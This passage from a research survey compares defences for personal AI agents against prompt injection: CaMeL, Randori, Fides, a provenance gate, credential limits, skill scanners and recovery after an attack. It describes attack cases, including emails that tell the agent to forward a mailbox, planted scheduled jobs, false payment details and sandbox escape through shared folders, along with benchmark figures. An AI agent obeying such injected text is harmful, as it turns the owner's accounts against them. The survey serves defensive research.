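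Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Training lowers the chance of success, while limits on what the agent can do reduce the damage. If a fraudster sends 1,000 emails and 2% of them work, restricting the agent that reads them means the 20 successful emails produce false summaries instead of stolen mailboxes. The restriction can't reduce the number of false summaries because writing summaries is the agent's job, but better training would.

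Neither is enough when a job has to act on what a stranger wrote. An agent that pays emailed invoices must be able to read the emails and make payments. A strict limit blocks the job, and a looser one leaves the model or a person to decide whether to pay.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In information-flow control, an older computer security technique, software labels data by its source or sensitivity and checks the labels before the data reaches a sensitive action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this technique with Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

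Suppose the owner asks the agent to find the accountant's latest email and send its figures to a business partner. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the figures. An interpreter runs the program and labels each extracted value. Before making each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

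An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect because the program has no such step. But the email could still supply a false value, such as a new address for the partner. The labels let a policy refuse to send private figures to an address that came from an untrusted email.

CaMeL is very secure in tests, but papers differ on how much usefulness it loses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 but had a slightly higher attack success rate. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

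Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models, with its policy checks on and off. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of ordinary tasks, and 5 of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With them, no attack succeeded in 588 runs, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks. Most of the protection therefore came from planning before reading, while the checks caused most of the drop in task completion. The checks would probably look more worthwhile against an attacker who concentrated on supplying false values.

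In two of the five successes, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, which defeated the purpose of planning first. OpenClaw's original heartbeat prompt contained much the same instruction for HEARTBEAT.md, so this design would do little to protect such a job unless the policy checks were on.

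Garby and colleagues built an alternative called Randori, in which the planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data by writing the approvals into the program before the data is read. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, depending on the model, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Removing the advance approvals blocked this attack but lowered task completion by about 10 to 13 percentage points with the two models tested.

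The false account number in the invoice example raises the same difficulty. If the owner asks the agent to pay whatever account a document names, a label can show where the number came from but not whether it is correct.

### Fides: hiding untrusted text

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft design. Fides keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the previous result. It labels every item of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.

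The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or send a question about it to a quarantined model, whose answer also goes into a variable. Sometimes the main model needs the answer to choose its next step, for example when it must know whether an email asks for a meeting. The system can then restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, so the answer can't contain an attacker's instruction.

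Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no restriction. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed in each setting and the number of successful injections after the researchers removed misjudged cases.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
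| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Fides without checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. Its score fell because a single untrusted message in its context window made every later action untrusted too. Fides avoided some of this loss by hiding the message, and averaged 50% with the checks on.

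With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, Fides's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks doubled from 8 percentage points to 16. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* likewise predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models may therefore make strict limits more practical, in addition to resisting more attacks themselves.

Fides doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's answer is right. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends. These tests cover only single sessions. To protect later sessions, the labels would have to stay attached to whatever the agent saves.

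### The provenance gate

Maloyan and Namiot designed a gate that checks the provenance of content before an agent acts. Provenance is a record of which source the content came from.

The software that receives content attaches a label naming the channel, the person and the device, and the model can't edit this label. The owner decides which people and devices to trust, but can't trust a whole channel, because a channel such as Telegram may carry messages from both the owner and strangers.

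Content derived from several sources gets all their labels. If *c* is derived from *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then:

sources(*c*) = sources(*b*₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(*b*ₙ)

Summarizing or otherwise rewording a stranger's email therefore doesn't remove the stranger's label. Any tool call the model writes after reading the reworded text also carries the label, because the gate treats the call as derived from everything in the context window.

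The gate checks any action whose effects reach outside the agent, outlast the session or change something others will read. Examples include sending a message, installing a skill and changing the schedule. If every source is trusted, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the owner has to approve it.

For this approval, the software calculates a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact action. The digest covers the type of action, the content that led to it, its parameters, its destination and the device it runs on. Changing one character of a web address produces a different digest. The owner's approval applies to one digest, expires after a set time and works only once. The approval comes through a separate device that the model can't access, so the model can't approve its own action.

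Applied to the emailed health-check job, the gate works as follows:

| Event | Sources recorded |
|---|---|
| An email arrives with the tip and a web address | Attacker |
| The agent saves a summary that includes the address | Attacker |
| The owner asks for the health check | Owner |
| The agent reads the summary and writes the job | Owner and attacker |
| The gate checks the new job | Not all trusted, so it blocks the job until the owner approves |

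The gate checks where the address came from as well as who asked for the job, unlike OpenClaw's own check. The separate device shows the owner the full job, including its destination, before the owner decides whether to approve it. An owner could still approve a plausible-looking address, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may make mistakes when reading long requests.

### What the gate's theorem assumes

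Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate allows either has only trusted sources or has a fresh approval for that exact action. The proof depends on seven assumptions:

- Every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints, called hooks.
- The receiving software sets each label from the sender's verified identity, and the model can't change it.
- The gate can list everything that contributed to an action, and blocks the action if it can't.
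- Approvals arrive only through the separate channel.
- Nobody can forge the owner's signature on an approval.
- A permanent record of used approvals prevents anyone from using one twice.
- Nobody can find two different actions with the same digest.

The first is hard to guarantee because a skill's script can call the operating system directly, bypassing any hook. Maloyan and Namiot therefore also require a sandbox around the agent. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trusted source is honest. If a fraudster takes over the mailbox of an accountant the owner trusts, the fraudster's messages will have a trusted label.

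The reference code covers five of the ten hooks: incoming content, memory writing, memory retrieval, tool calls and schedule changes. These five are enough to block the health-check job in a test that uses stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. The code doesn't yet cover creating or loading skills, running shell commands, writing files or sending data out.

The gate has no results from real use, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it or measured how often it would interrupt an owner. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the OpenClaw project declined an earlier community proposal for similar defences for lack of evidence.

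### When labels spread

One objection is that untrusted labels will spread until nearly every action needs approval. The gate treats everything the model has read since the session began as a source for each action. If the agent reads a newsletter at seven, a message it sends at noon in the same session counts as partly derived from the newsletter. A single line labelled untrusted in MEMORY.md would have the same effect in every session that loads the file. In the Fides tests, this problem cut the ordinary agent's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93% to 20%.

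Asking the owner to approve each action isn't a good solution. Metere argues that busy people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Requests throughout the day might therefore protect the owner less than a few requests a week.

Developers can slow the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the main model, as Fides does. They can also start a fresh session for each email, or store memories separately by source so that the agent loads only those a task needs. Advance approval, as in Randori, allows some of the remaining tasks to go ahead but can let in false values. The objection therefore applies most strongly to agents that run one long session with a single shared memory file, as many personal agents do.

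### When nobody can approve

The gate is also difficult to use for scheduled runs because no owner is present to approve requests. In Metere's design, a request expires after a set time and counts as a refusal. This is safe, but the job fails, and an owner who finds no summary in the morning may grant broader permissions in response.

The owner could instead approve a narrow job in advance. For a morning inbox summary, the owner might allow the agent to read one mailbox and send plain text to the owner's Telegram account, once a day until the end of the month. A fraudster's email could still falsify the summary but couldn't make the agent send it elsewhere.

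As specified, Maloyan and Namiot's gate can't give this permission, because tomorrow's summary will have different text and therefore a different digest. It would need approvals that fix the destination but not the text. Metere's design has something similar. Once a trusted reviewer has examined a skill, the harness lets the skill use its declared capabilities and targets without further approval, and logs each use.

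Some jobs can't be narrowed this way. An agent that pays bills as they arrive gets the account numbers and amounts from emails. It could prepare the payments overnight and leave them for the owner to approve. Metere makes a related distinction between changes the harness can undo, such as an edit to a local file, and those it can't, such as a sent email. An unattended run could make the reversible changes and leave the rest until morning.

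### Separate sessions and schedule approval

Running an agent's background checks in a separate session keeps the forum posts and emails it reads there out of the context window when the owner next writes. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest this would help, since false posts had no effect in a new session unless the user had asked the agent to save something.

Running background tasks in a separate session doesn't stop false information from spreading through shared memory. A developer could prevent this by making memory read-only for background runs, or by having them save notes to a separate file for the owner to review. However, a background check would then know less about what the owner is working on and would be less able to judge which messages are urgent.

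Requiring the owner to approve schedule changes is probably one of the less burdensome controls, because an owner creates jobs far less often than an agent calls tools. The health-check attack would get past a simple check that the owner had asked for the job. A useful approval screen would therefore show the job's instructions, its permissions, where it sends results, and which of these details came from someone other than the owner.

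Approval also has to cover edits to existing jobs, including their scratch notes.

### Credentials that expire

A planted job can do only what its credentials allow. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent state, describes several ways to restrict those credentials.

In one design, an agent's delegated authority expires soon after the agent that granted it stops running. Another design limits how many times a credential can be used rather than how long it lasts. This suits scheduled work because a job that runs every half hour could use a 24-hour credential 48 times, whereas a credential limited to one use a day allows only one run, however often the timer fires.

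A broker can also hold the owner's keys and make permitted calls on the agent's behalf. An attacker who injects an instruction then can't use it to steal a key, but may still misuse the calls the broker allows. For tool servers, one design ties each permission to a signed version of the tool's definition, so the permission lapses if the operator changes the definition.

These measures can also stop legitimate jobs. For example, a morning summary may stop while its owner is on holiday because a credential expires and nobody renews it.

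### Signed skills and sandboxes

A signature proves that a particular person or company endorsed a skill's files and that nobody has changed them since. In Metere's design, the harness also rejects an older signed version once it has received a newer one, so an attacker can't bring back a version with known flaws. But a signature doesn't show what the skill does. A correctly signed and pinned skill can still fetch new instructions, as in the attacks on linked pages.

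Metere therefore gives each skill one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. An unverified skill needs approval for every action that can't be undone. A trusted signer has examined a declared skill and vouched for its stated capabilities. The tested level requires adversarial testing, and the formal level requires a mathematical proof. This should reduce the number of approvals, but somebody has to do the checking, which is easier for a company than for a single owner. Metere gives no measurements of how well the levels work.

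A sandbox limits what a skill can do while it runs. It can block a script's access to the owner's files or the network, even if the script became harmful only after review. These limits also break skills that need that access, and they don't stop a script from sending stolen data to an address permitted for legitimate uploads.

Shared folders can weaken a sandbox. In one of Maloyan and Namiot's sketches, a member of a group chat gets the agent to write a skill in a sandboxed session. If the owner has allowed that session to write to the workspace, the skill ends up in a folder that the unsandboxed main session also uses. OpenClaw doesn't allow this write access by default, but an owner might enable it for convenience.

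### Analysis before installation

A scanner can reject some malicious skills before they run. Zhao and colleagues built one called SCS, which translates a skill's written instructions into simple program steps, such as reading a file or sending data. It then links these steps to the skill's scripts and uses fixed rules to determine where data comes from, how sensitive it is and where it goes. SCS can therefore connect the presentation skill's "backup" instruction to the script that uploads the file.

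Zhao and colleagues compared eight scanners on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. For the six that use a language model, the table gives averages over five models. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SCS | 95.2% | 24% |
| MalSkills | 93.7% | 60% |
| SkillFortify | 91.5% | 68% |
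| Skill-Scanner | 89.7% | 53% |
| SkillSpector | 88.2% | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.3% | 18% |
| SkillLeakBench | 47.0% | 16% |
| MASB | 36.1% | 19% |

SCS did best overall, but its developers also assembled the benchmark, and scanners tend to look better in their own developers' tests. SkillFortify, for example, raised no false alarms in Bhardwaj's test on artificial skills but flagged about 80 of the 117 harmless skills in this benchmark. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 95% to 99.7% and false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 18.7% for AI-Infra-Guard, depending on the model. That test used different skills and mostly different models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

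False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless skills a test includes. SCS flagged about 24% of the harmless skills in the benchmark but less than 3% across ClawHub. The benchmark's harmless skills included some of the most-installed ones, which may do more and therefore look riskier.

SCS used an average of 13.7 million tokens on the benchmark, or about 59,000 per skill, so a registry could afford to scan every new version. But SCS can't reliably identify files or values that are determined only when a script runs, so a sandbox remains useful for malicious skills that the scanner misses.

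### Recovery after a plant

If these controls fail, the owner has to find everything the attacker changed. The owner should turn off the timers first, because a job that runs every half hour could restore a deleted note during the cleanup. The owner should also copy the run history, which OpenClaw deletes after seven days, and revoke any credentials the agent could access.

Ding and colleagues point out that deleting one record can leave copies in logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and skills. Together with the attacks already described, this gives a long list of places to inspect:

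| Place | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Memory files and daily logs | The planted text, and any summary or rewording of it |
| Search indexes and caches | Copies that remain after the original is gone |
| Scheduled jobs | Unfamiliar jobs, edited notes and changed destinations |
| Instruction files and skills | New lines in AGENTS.md or SOUL.md, and skills the agent wrote itself |
| Plugins, tool servers and settings | New connections, and weaker approval rules |
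| Files outside the workspace | Changes to scripts and startup files |
| Connected accounts | Messages sent, files shared and credentials still in use |
| Other people's agents | Text that the compromised agent passed on |

An unfamiliar memory isn't necessarily malicious. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user asking. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that an attacker's text can distort an agent's logs and remain there for later sessions to reuse. An owner who asks the same agent to investigate may therefore expose it to the attack again.

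Source labels would make the search easier, because the owner could list every item derived from the attacker's email. This would work only if the labels were kept each time the agent summarised its notes.

Restoring a backup from before the attack avoids some of this work, but the owner has to know when the attack began and loses any legitimate notes made since the backup. Restoring also can't unsend an email or reverse a payment. The restored agent may even repeat a payment because it has no record of it, and may regain an approval it had already used. Ding and colleagues describe research that addresses this by keeping a permanent record of outside actions and checking it after a restore. The record of used approvals in Maloyan and Namiot's gate would similarly have to stay out of the backup.

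Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's state. Those 27 include works on restoring a stored fact, undoing part of a task and reversing an outside action, which is the hardest of the three. The survey isn't exhaustive, but none of the works it covers reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state was corrupted, or what resources it took.

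Ways to measure recovery are starting to appear. MEMPROBE tests whether an agent's memory can be recovered, regardless of whether the agent completed its task, and MTTR-A measures how long a group of agents takes to detect and recover from faulty reasoning. A test for background agents could plant a memory and a scheduled job, let the agent run for a week, perform the cleanup, and check whether either still works.
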